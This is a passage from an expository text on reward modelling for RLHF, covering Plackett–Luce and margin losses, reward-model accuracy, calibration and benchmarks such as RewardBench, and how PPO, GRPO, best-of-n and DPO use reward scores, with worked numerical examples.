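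Raters also differ from one another. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that, when the data doesn't record what those differences depend on, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit.

### Learning from whole rankings

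The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its strength, again e^r, divided by the total strength of the responses still available. Suppose stories A, B and C have strengths 9, 3 and 1, which match the 75 percent preferences in the earlier example. The probability that A comes first is 9/13, and the probability that B then beats C is 3/4, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 9/13 × 3/4 = 27/52, or about 52 percent. With only two responses, the calculation is the same as Bradley–Terry.

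A Plackett–Luce loss treats the ranking as one observation, whereas InstructGPT's method splits it into pairs and averages their losses. Lambert mentions that the Starling models, early open models trained with RLHF, used a Plackett–Luce loss.

The extension also assumes that adding a response to the list doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Suppose half of raters prefer a cheerful story and half a sad one, and we add a near-copy of the cheerful story to the list. The sad story should still come first half the time, but Plackett–Luce gives the three stories equal strengths and predicts that it will come first only a third of the time. Near-copies are common when all the responses come from the same language model.

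### Using the strength of a preference

The standard loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same choice. Meta's Llama 2 used a margin loss to keep the difference. It subtracts a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

In Lambert's example, a rater has given one response 5 out of 5 and the other 2, so the margin is 3. If the reward model's scores for the two responses also differ by 3, the loss is 0.693, the same as the standard loss for equal scores, so training continues to push the scores apart. The drawback is that the difference between the model's scores no longer corresponds directly to the odds of a preference. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished at larger scale.

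Wang and colleagues proposed Scaled Bradley–Terry, a simpler way to use the same information. It multiplies the standard loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the preferred response was rated "slightly better", "better" or "much better". A "much better" pair therefore counts as if it appeared three times in the data, but the loss sets no minimum distance between the two scores.

Regression on ratings does not use comparisons. Raters score each response separately, and the reward model learns to predict the rating by minimizing the squared error. Its scores have a fixed meaning. On the scale Wang and colleagues used, for example, 0 is unhelpful and 4 is perfectly helpful. This largely removes prompt-dependent offsets, because each rating sets the level of a score directly. It also lets a developer discard every response that scores below a chosen threshold. But it relies on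 raters using the scale in the same way.

### A matched comparison of ratings and choices

Researchers could not easily tell whether regression or Bradley–Terry worked better, because public datasets contained either ratings or comparisons, usually of different responses. Wang and colleagues therefore had raters both rate and compare the same pairs of responses in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset. Raters first scored each response on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much.

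The two kinds of judgment mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But the comparisons sometimes showed differences that the ratings missed. In 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one response.

Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or the average was close to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 for the raw preferences to 0.88 for the final set. Some of that rise was inevitable, since the procedure kept the verdicts that agreed. It also removed the closest comparisons, so the experiment shows how the methods perform on fairly clear preferences.

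The researchers then trained reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. In each task, the reward model should give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
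| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated parameters | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch were 0.3 points apart, too little to rank the methods. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it. The scaled loss supports this, since it beat the standard loss by 1.2 points. But the margin loss uses the same information and gained nothing, so how a loss uses preference strength matters too.

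Combining the two kinds of data worked best. The researchers first trained a regression model, then trained it further on the comparisons. This raised the score to 93.7 with the scaled loss, but the standard and margin losses did not improve on the regression model. For the final result, they increased the change in parameters between the regression model and the combined one by about half.

In October 2024, that model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench. But the experiment used one language model and fewer than 7,000 training pairs. RewardBench also checks only which response gets the higher score, so a model could do well on it and still get the sizes of the gaps between scores wrong.

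### Inferring strength from other signals

Raters' statements about how strongly they prefer a response can be unreliable, and collecting them takes time. ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues developed, infers strength from signals that developers may already have, such as how quickly a rater chose or how many raters agreed. Quick choices often indicate strong preferences, but some people answer everything quickly. The method therefore compares these signals only within a group of choices, such as all those by one rater, and uses only their rank order.

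If a rater takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, ResponseRank treats the first preference as stronger and trains the reward model to give the first pair a wider gap between its two scores. It applies the Plackett–Luce formula to these gaps, with a fixed value of zero at the bottom of each ranking. Every gap should rank above zero because the chosen response in each pair should have the higher score. If a group contains only one comparison, its gap g is ranked only against zero. The probability of the correct ranking is then e^g / (e^g + 1), the sigmoid of g, so the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

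Two comparisons, one quick and one slow, show the difference. If the reward model gives the quick choice a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the ResponseRank loss is about 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, it is about 1.53. The total Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how quickly each choice was made.

In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61 to 83 percent of the data. On MultiPref, the version that used real response times performed poorly, possibly because raters also had to grade their preference and explain it, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Using the strength raters stated, "slight" or "clear", improved the RewardBench 2 result by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

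Agreement between raters worked better. MultiPref has four judgments of each pair, and ranking pairs by how much the raters agreed raised the RewardBench 2 result by 3 points over Bradley–Terry. This version also matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30 percent fewer pairs. This doesn't save human work, because several people must judge each pair to measure agreement, and most developers pay for only one judgment. Another weakness, as in the spelling example, is that everyone may agree about something trivial.

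In a control experiment, a version of ResponseRank that ranked the pairs at random still beat the three-pass Bradley–Terry model at predicting held-out MultiPref choices, so some of the improvement there came from the form of the loss, which seems to limit overfitting. On RewardBench 2, ResponseRank helped only when the rankings used informative signals. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies for simulated robots and a driving task. These generally did better with ResponseRank, though the differences were often within the margin of error. The researchers have not yet tested the method in large-scale language model training.

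## How well reward models predict human judgments

Developers test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training. Its held-out accuracy is the share of those comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Guessing between two responses gives 50 percent accuracy on average.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas calibration also depends on the gap between the scores, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a probability. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls a model well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the true ones. Across all comparisons where the model gives one response a 70 percent chance of being chosen, raters should choose that response 70 percent of the time.

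Researchers can't determine the true probability for a pair from one rater's choice, so they sort the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident about 100 comparisons and gets 75 right, and 60 percent confident about another 100 and gets 60 right. The differences are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 7.5 points.

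A reward model can do well on accuracy and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the predictions more confident, so a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident. A model that predicts 50 percent for every pair can be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help identify which response people prefer.

### The limit set by the raters

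If 75 percent of raters prefer one story about a bear to another, the best prediction for any rater is the more popular story. Even a perfect reward model would therefore be right only 75 percent of the time on this pair.

This limit is usually higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. Two random raters agree about these stories 62.5 percent of the time, because both choose the favourite 56.25 percent of the time and both choose the other story 6.25 percent. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6 percent of the time. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, about 84 percent of raters preferred the favourite, and a perfect reward model would be about 84 percent accurate. If raters were unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided about the rest, it could reach only 72.6 percent.

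Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of the held-out raters with 69.6 percent. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the raters shared. Without knowing how the raters' disagreement was distributed, it is hard to tell whether 72.4 percent is close to the highest accuracy possible or more than ten points below it.

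### Benchmarks with a right answer

Most pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), the test on which Wang and colleagues compared ratings with choices, have a fairly clear right answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) explains that RewardBench's coding pairs, for example, contrast a working program with a buggy one, while its safety pairs test whether a refusal was appropriate. Disagreement between people therefore limits accuracy much less on this test, which helps explain how the best models could reach about 94 percent.

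*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them real user requests that other tests had not used. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones and gets credit only if the right one scores highest, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

Each domain needed its own way of deciding which responses were correct. For factuality, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked compliance. The researchers chose mathematical answers by majority vote among the responses and then checked them by hand. For safety, they used written criteria and human checks of whether a response should have complied or refused. In the focus domain, the wrong responses answered a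 slightly altered version of the prompt.

The sixth domain, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 percent on focus but 66.3 percent on precise instructions. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, though part of that drop comes from the format, which has three wrong responses instead of one. A model that ranks the right response above any one wrong response 94 percent of the time will rank it above all three 83 percent of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

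Chance levels vary even within one benchmark. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports in sets of two, three or four. One small model, based on Mistral 7B, picked the better of two reports 60.5 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent, and the best of four 51.5 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. It put all four in the correct order 24.2 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for random ordering.

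*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes three other widely used tests. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small differences in content when length, formatting and style vary. JudgeBench tests whether it can identify which of two complex responses is objectively more correct. PPE Preference measures agreement with real human preferences on 16,038 pairs. The table combines results from Malik and colleagues, *WildReward* (2026), *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *Skill-RM* (2026) for two reward models from the same developer.

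| Benchmark | What decides the better response | Chance | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly correctness and safety | 50% | 94.3% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly correctness and safety | 25% | 75.3% | 84.1% |
| RM-Bench | Correctness, with varied style | 50% | 67.6% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness | 50% | 66.5% | 80.0% |
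| PPE Preference | People's choices | 50% | 63.6% | – |

The older model's 94.3 percent on RewardBench is a poor guide to its other results. It scored 42.1 percent on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which is worse than guessing, probably because misleading style influenced its scores more than content did. The newer model does much better on the tests of correctness.

### Predicting what people choose

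Accuracy on real human choices is lower. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 891 pairs in which a person had picked a clear winner. The researchers' proprietary model predicted about 75 percent of the winners and a public model about 62 percent. The proprietary model was most accurate on mathematics, at 87.5 percent, and was between 71 and 74 percent accurate in the other domains.

These results aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4 percent, because the prompts and the people were different. They also don't show how much room is left for improvement, since that would require several people to judge each pair. Predicting a particular user's choices is also difficult. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76 percent in any of the three domains, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a related 20-billion-parameter model in all of them.

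Fewer researchers report calibration than accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model with 90.9 percent accuracy on RewardBench and a calibration error of 5.2 percent. An ordinary language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had 69.6 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 26.7 percent. The researchers measured calibration against verified labels after grouping the scores into "bad", "normal" and "good". A model could do well on this measure and still be poor at predicting how evenly people would split on a contested pair of responses.

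### When prompts or responses change

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. But the policy changes during reinforcement learning and soon writes kinds of responses that were rare in that source. This difference between the training data and later inputs is called distribution shift.

More comparisons from the same source may not make a reward model more accurate on the policy's new responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons give the best fit only for the responses in the training data. For example, if only one in a hundred bear stories in the training data has a sad ending, the model might misjudge sad endings with little effect on its training loss. If the policy then starts writing sad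 endings half the time, the same error affects half of its stories.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of changing prompts and changing responses separately. It used a public reward model and the English summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' work, with the prompts, the responses or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

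| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced reward-model accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. This is a problem for RLHF because policy training changes the responses. Calibration error also rose when the responses changed, but fell slightly when only the prompts did.

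The researchers then inserted, deleted or replaced random words to create shifts of different sizes. With moderate damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original English text, because the model was close to guessing and its predicted probabilities reflected this. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model judged summaries partly without using the text they summarized.

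LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random words resemble any real shift, and the original preferences may not hold for badly damaged text. Their reward model was also small by current standards. A newer paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared accuracy on a policy's own responses with accuracy on responses from a public dataset. A reward model trained only on the public responses scored 76.2 percent on responses of that kind but 58.7 percent on the policy's. Another, trained only on the policy's responses, scored 63.0 percent on the public ones and 66.0 percent on the policy's. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked these two in the wrong order for training that policy.

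Calibration sometimes holds during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language model judge that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. The researchers used it to train a small policy for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. This was a short run on questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that a model of human preferences would stay calibrated for as long.

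### Accuracy and the trained policy

A benchmark is useful to developers if the reward models that do well on it also produce better responses. RewardBench 2 is useful in this way for best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, and used each of 113 reward models to choose among them. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected.

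Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 percent on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, provided they suited the language model being trained.

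Even when a reward model scored high, the policy improved much less if the reward model had started from a different language model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of downloading the top scorer.

Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. But *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) found that the more accurate of two reward models trained a better search agent. The share of the agent's attempts that earned one of the top three grades rose from 19.1 to 40.2 percent with the more accurate reward model, and to about 30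 percent with the other. Two reward models are too few to establish a trend, but the benchmark may have predicted the training results because it closely matched the training task.

### Same ranking, different spacing

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores. Suppose a policy writes good, ordinary and dull bear stories equally often, and gibberish almost never. Their true qualities are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the average is 2. A simplified training step multiplies each story's probability by e^((score − average score)/3), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

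| Reward model | Good | Ordinary | Dull | Gibberish | Pairs in the right order | Average quality after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2.22 |
| Bunched | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2.02 |
| One mistake | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 2.13 |

The evenly spaced and bunched models rank the stories identically, but nearly all of the bunched model's score range separates stories from gibberish, which the policy rarely writes, so the policy barely improves. The model with one mistake ranks dull stories above ordinary ones but still produces a better policy, because it scores good stories clearly higher. Multiplying the bunched scores by ten would fix the problem here, but it would also stretch the scores on prompts where they were already well spaced.

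Razin and colleagues call this spread the reward variance. It is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, over the responses the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). If nothing else changes, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to both true quality and the score. The proof assumes exact, very small training steps, so the researchers also ran experiments.

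One experiment used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with five learned reward models, with the gold reward itself, and with a version of the gold reward whose scores were compressed into a narrower range without changing their order. The compressed version was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly.

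After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold reward. Accuracy on the public dataset's responses had a correlation of −0.51, but the researchers had built the squeezed model to be accurate but slow to train with, and with so few reward models, that one model strongly affects the figure. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the learned reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

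High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, without a matching rise in the gold reward. The best reward model also varied with the policy, because each policy produces different responses, and a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly.

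Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful differences between scores. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that if a score is a calibrated probability of success, it introduces no systematic bias into training. This holds only if the errors at each score are unrelated to the kind of response. Suppose a reward model gives 0.7 to equal numbers of long and short answers, and 60 percent of the long ones and 80 percent of the short ones are correct. The model is calibrated at 0.7, but training on these scores wouldn't teach the policy to prefer the short answers.

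Sometimes a policy's responses to a question differ too little in quality for a judge to separate them. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and in 57 percent of these groups the answers were all correct or all incorrect. Those groups gave the policy almost no usable signal with either the well-calibrated judge or a less calibrated one.

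## How the score changes the language model

In the last stage of RLHF, the training algorithm tries to maximize this objective for each prompt x:

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β × KL(policy from reference model)

The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily training penalizes divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, one extra nat of divergence improves the training objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1.

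### The best possible policy

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of a probability ratio, so the objective for one prompt is the average, over the policy's responses, of a penalized score:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the fact that one formula gives the policy with the highest average:

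π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π* is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into:

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

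Suppose the reference model has only three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.35, with a divergence of 0.32 nats. At β = 0.5, it rises to 1.76, with a divergence of 0.92 nats. A policy that always wrote C would have an average score of 2 but a divergence of 1.61 nats, so its objective at β = 1 would be 0.39, lower than the unchanged model's 0.70 and the optimum's 1.03.

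Adding 100 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, e^(100/β). The prompt-dependent offsets that comparisons can't determine therefore have no effect on the optimum. But the scale of the scores matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that works with one reward model may be much too low or too high for another.

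Developers can't calculate π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so it has around 16 billion possible two-token responses. Training instead moves the model toward π* by sampling responses.

### One training step

The policy writes text by picking separate tokens, so calculus can't trace how a small change in the model's parameters would affect the score through the text. But it can find the direction in which to change the parameters to make a given response more probable, and policy-gradient algorithms need calculus only for this. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of his textbook, writes their update as that direction multiplied by a number for how good the response was.

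Suppose the policy writes a bear story and the reward model gives it a score of 2.0. The story's log probability is 3 nats higher under the policy than under the reference model, so at β = 0.1 the penalized score is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the penalized score the policy usually gets on this prompt. If the baseline is 1.2, the difference, called the advantage, is 0.5, and the algorithm makes the story's tokens slightly more probable. A story with a penalized score of 0.9 would have an advantage of −0.3, so the algorithm would make its tokens less probable. The algorithm averages these changes over a batch of responses to many prompts, updates the parameters, and samples again from the new policy.

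Without the baseline, training would still be right on average, but much noisier. Suppose every response to a prompt scores between 100 and 102. Every sampled response then gets a large push upwards, even if it is worse than the others. The shared part of these pushes cancels out over enough samples, because the probabilities must add up to one, but with only a few samples it remains and makes the two-point difference that matters hard to detect. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that prompt-dependent offsets leave the optimum unchanged but can make learning unstable.

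The penalized score also explains why training settles. In the three-response example with β = 1, responses A, B and C all have a penalized score of 1.03 at the optimum. None is better than average, so every advantage is zero.

### Dividing one score among many tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The simplest policy-gradient method therefore gives every token in the response the same advantage. If a bear story has a dull opening and a wonderful ending, the update makes both more probable. But the dull opening will also appear in stories with poor endings, where the update makes it less probable. Over many samples, the updates consistently favor or discourage the tokens that affect the score, while their effects on other tokens mostly cancel.

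Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is designed to assign credit more precisely. It trains an additional language model, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Roughly, a token's advantage is how much it changes this prediction. If the value model predicts 1.2 after the opening of the bear story and 1.9 after the seal appears, the tokens in between share an advantage of 0.7. If the finished story then receives a reward of 1.7, the remaining tokens share an advantage of −0.2. Errors in the value model's predictions make these advantages less accurate.

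Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value model from the reward model. The reward model gave its score at the end of the response, but they subtracted the KL penalty at each token, so a token that the reference model was very unlikely to write lowered the reward at that position.

### Three ways to set the baseline

The value model makes PPO computationally demanding. Lambert counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model, which is a large language model that also needs training. Algorithms that need less compute calculate the baseline from other responses to the same prompt instead of using a value model.

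REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, can use a leave-one-out baseline. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average of the whole group, including the response itself. Its original version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For four bear stories with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the advantages are:

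| Score | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Score minus group average | GRPO advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.60 |

The leave-one-out advantages are exactly four-thirds of the differences from the group average. With n responses the factor is n/(n − 1), so the choice of baseline changes only the size of the step. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a bigger difference, because it puts every prompt on the same scale. This helps when a reward model gives good responses similar scores, but it also magnifies meaningless differences between responses of equal quality. If all the scores are identical, the policy learns nothing from the group under either method.

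PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. Generating responses is slow, so developers can update the policy several times on the same batch. After the first update, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio. With a clipping range of 0.2, raising a good token's probability more than 20 percent above its value at generation brings no further benefit to the training objective. Clipping restricts each batch separately, so the policy can still change a lot over thousands of batches, and the KL penalty is used to keep it close to the reference model.

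GRPO adopted the same clipping. But in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the proof for PPO's correction relies on a separate advantage for each step, while GRPO uses one for the whole response. They therefore generated new responses for every GRPO update.

### Best-of-n

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling n responses from the reference model and returning the one with the highest reward score. Rafailov and colleagues used this method, called best-of-n, as a benchmark because it shows what a reward model can achieve without the difficulties of PPO. It requires generating n responses for every answer a user receives. In their dialogue experiment, the gains levelled off at around 128 responses.

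Best-of-n shifts the distribution of responses just as training does, and there is a formula for how far. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n returns that response only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so it multiplies the response's probability by n × u^(n − 1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns gives a KL divergence of:

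log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.86 for n = 128. The formula assumes that no two responses tie, and ties make the true divergence lower. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many responses, so best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses to each prompt to reach the 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues held one of their policies.

### Training on comparisons directly

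Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Any policy π is the optimal one for some reward function, and solving the formula for that reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still impossible to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so β log Z(x) cancels. In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A, a gap of 2, which is the same as the gap between their scores.

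A policy's log-ratios can therefore take the place of the reward model's scores, and the reward model's training loss becomes a loss for the policy:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)))

A developer needs only the comparisons and the probabilities that the two models give to each response. There is no separate reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. Each update makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with a larger step when the log-ratios rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

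In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58 percent of the time. In a test of writing positive film reviews, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since that reward was exact, PPO's disadvantage there came from the optimization.

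One weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the relative probability of two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the chosen response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls, and the freed probability goes to responses that no rater has compared. The loss on a single judgment also keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, as it does for a reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, so nothing in the loss actively keeps the policy close to the reference model before it gets there. PPO computes the KL penalty on responses the policy is currently generating.

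### Fresh responses matter more than the loss

Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses. PPO and GRPO are online, meaning they train on the policy's latest responses. Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the effect of this difference separately from the choice of algorithm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same reward model throughout. For DPO, the reward model scored a group of responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They varied how often they updated the model that wrote the responses to the latest policy. They also ran a parallel experiment on mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

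| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, replaced every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, replaced every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well a model follows open-ended requests, here with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both were far ahead of offline DPO. Replacing the model that writes responses only once every 10 updates gave most of the benefit, and it means the computers generating responses don't have to wait for each update. The results come from one starting model, and no people judged the responses. Online DPO also gives up much of DPO's original simplicity, since it needs a reward model or fresh human judgments to label the new responses.

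Dozens of variants of DPO change its loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions, including the original, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five runs each. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than the original on school mathematics problems. One variant, SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response, scored 11.5 points lower than the original. In a separate comparison of models that size, a form of GRPO scored 58.0 percent, supervised fine-tuning 54.4 percent and DPO 49.1 percent.

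The ranking changed with a 7-billion-parameter model, where SimPO came first with 85.8 percent and DPO reached 83.9 percent. Li did not run GRPO at that size, so we can't tell whether its advantage lasts. The methods also performed almost equally on harder mathematics and on general tests. The training pairs came from problems with known answers, so the results are evidence about the algorithms but only weak evidence about learning from human preferences.

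A reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO and can't add information about what people prefer, so it is puzzling that it helps. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that offline and online methods have the same optimum if the policy and reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimization is exact. They then used summarization experiments to look for the assumption that fails in practice. The explanation that held up best was that judging is often simpler than writing. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for what makes a good summary, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule, while DPO has to find the whole policy directly from the comparisons. They say they can't conclusively rule out a role for the other explanations they tested.

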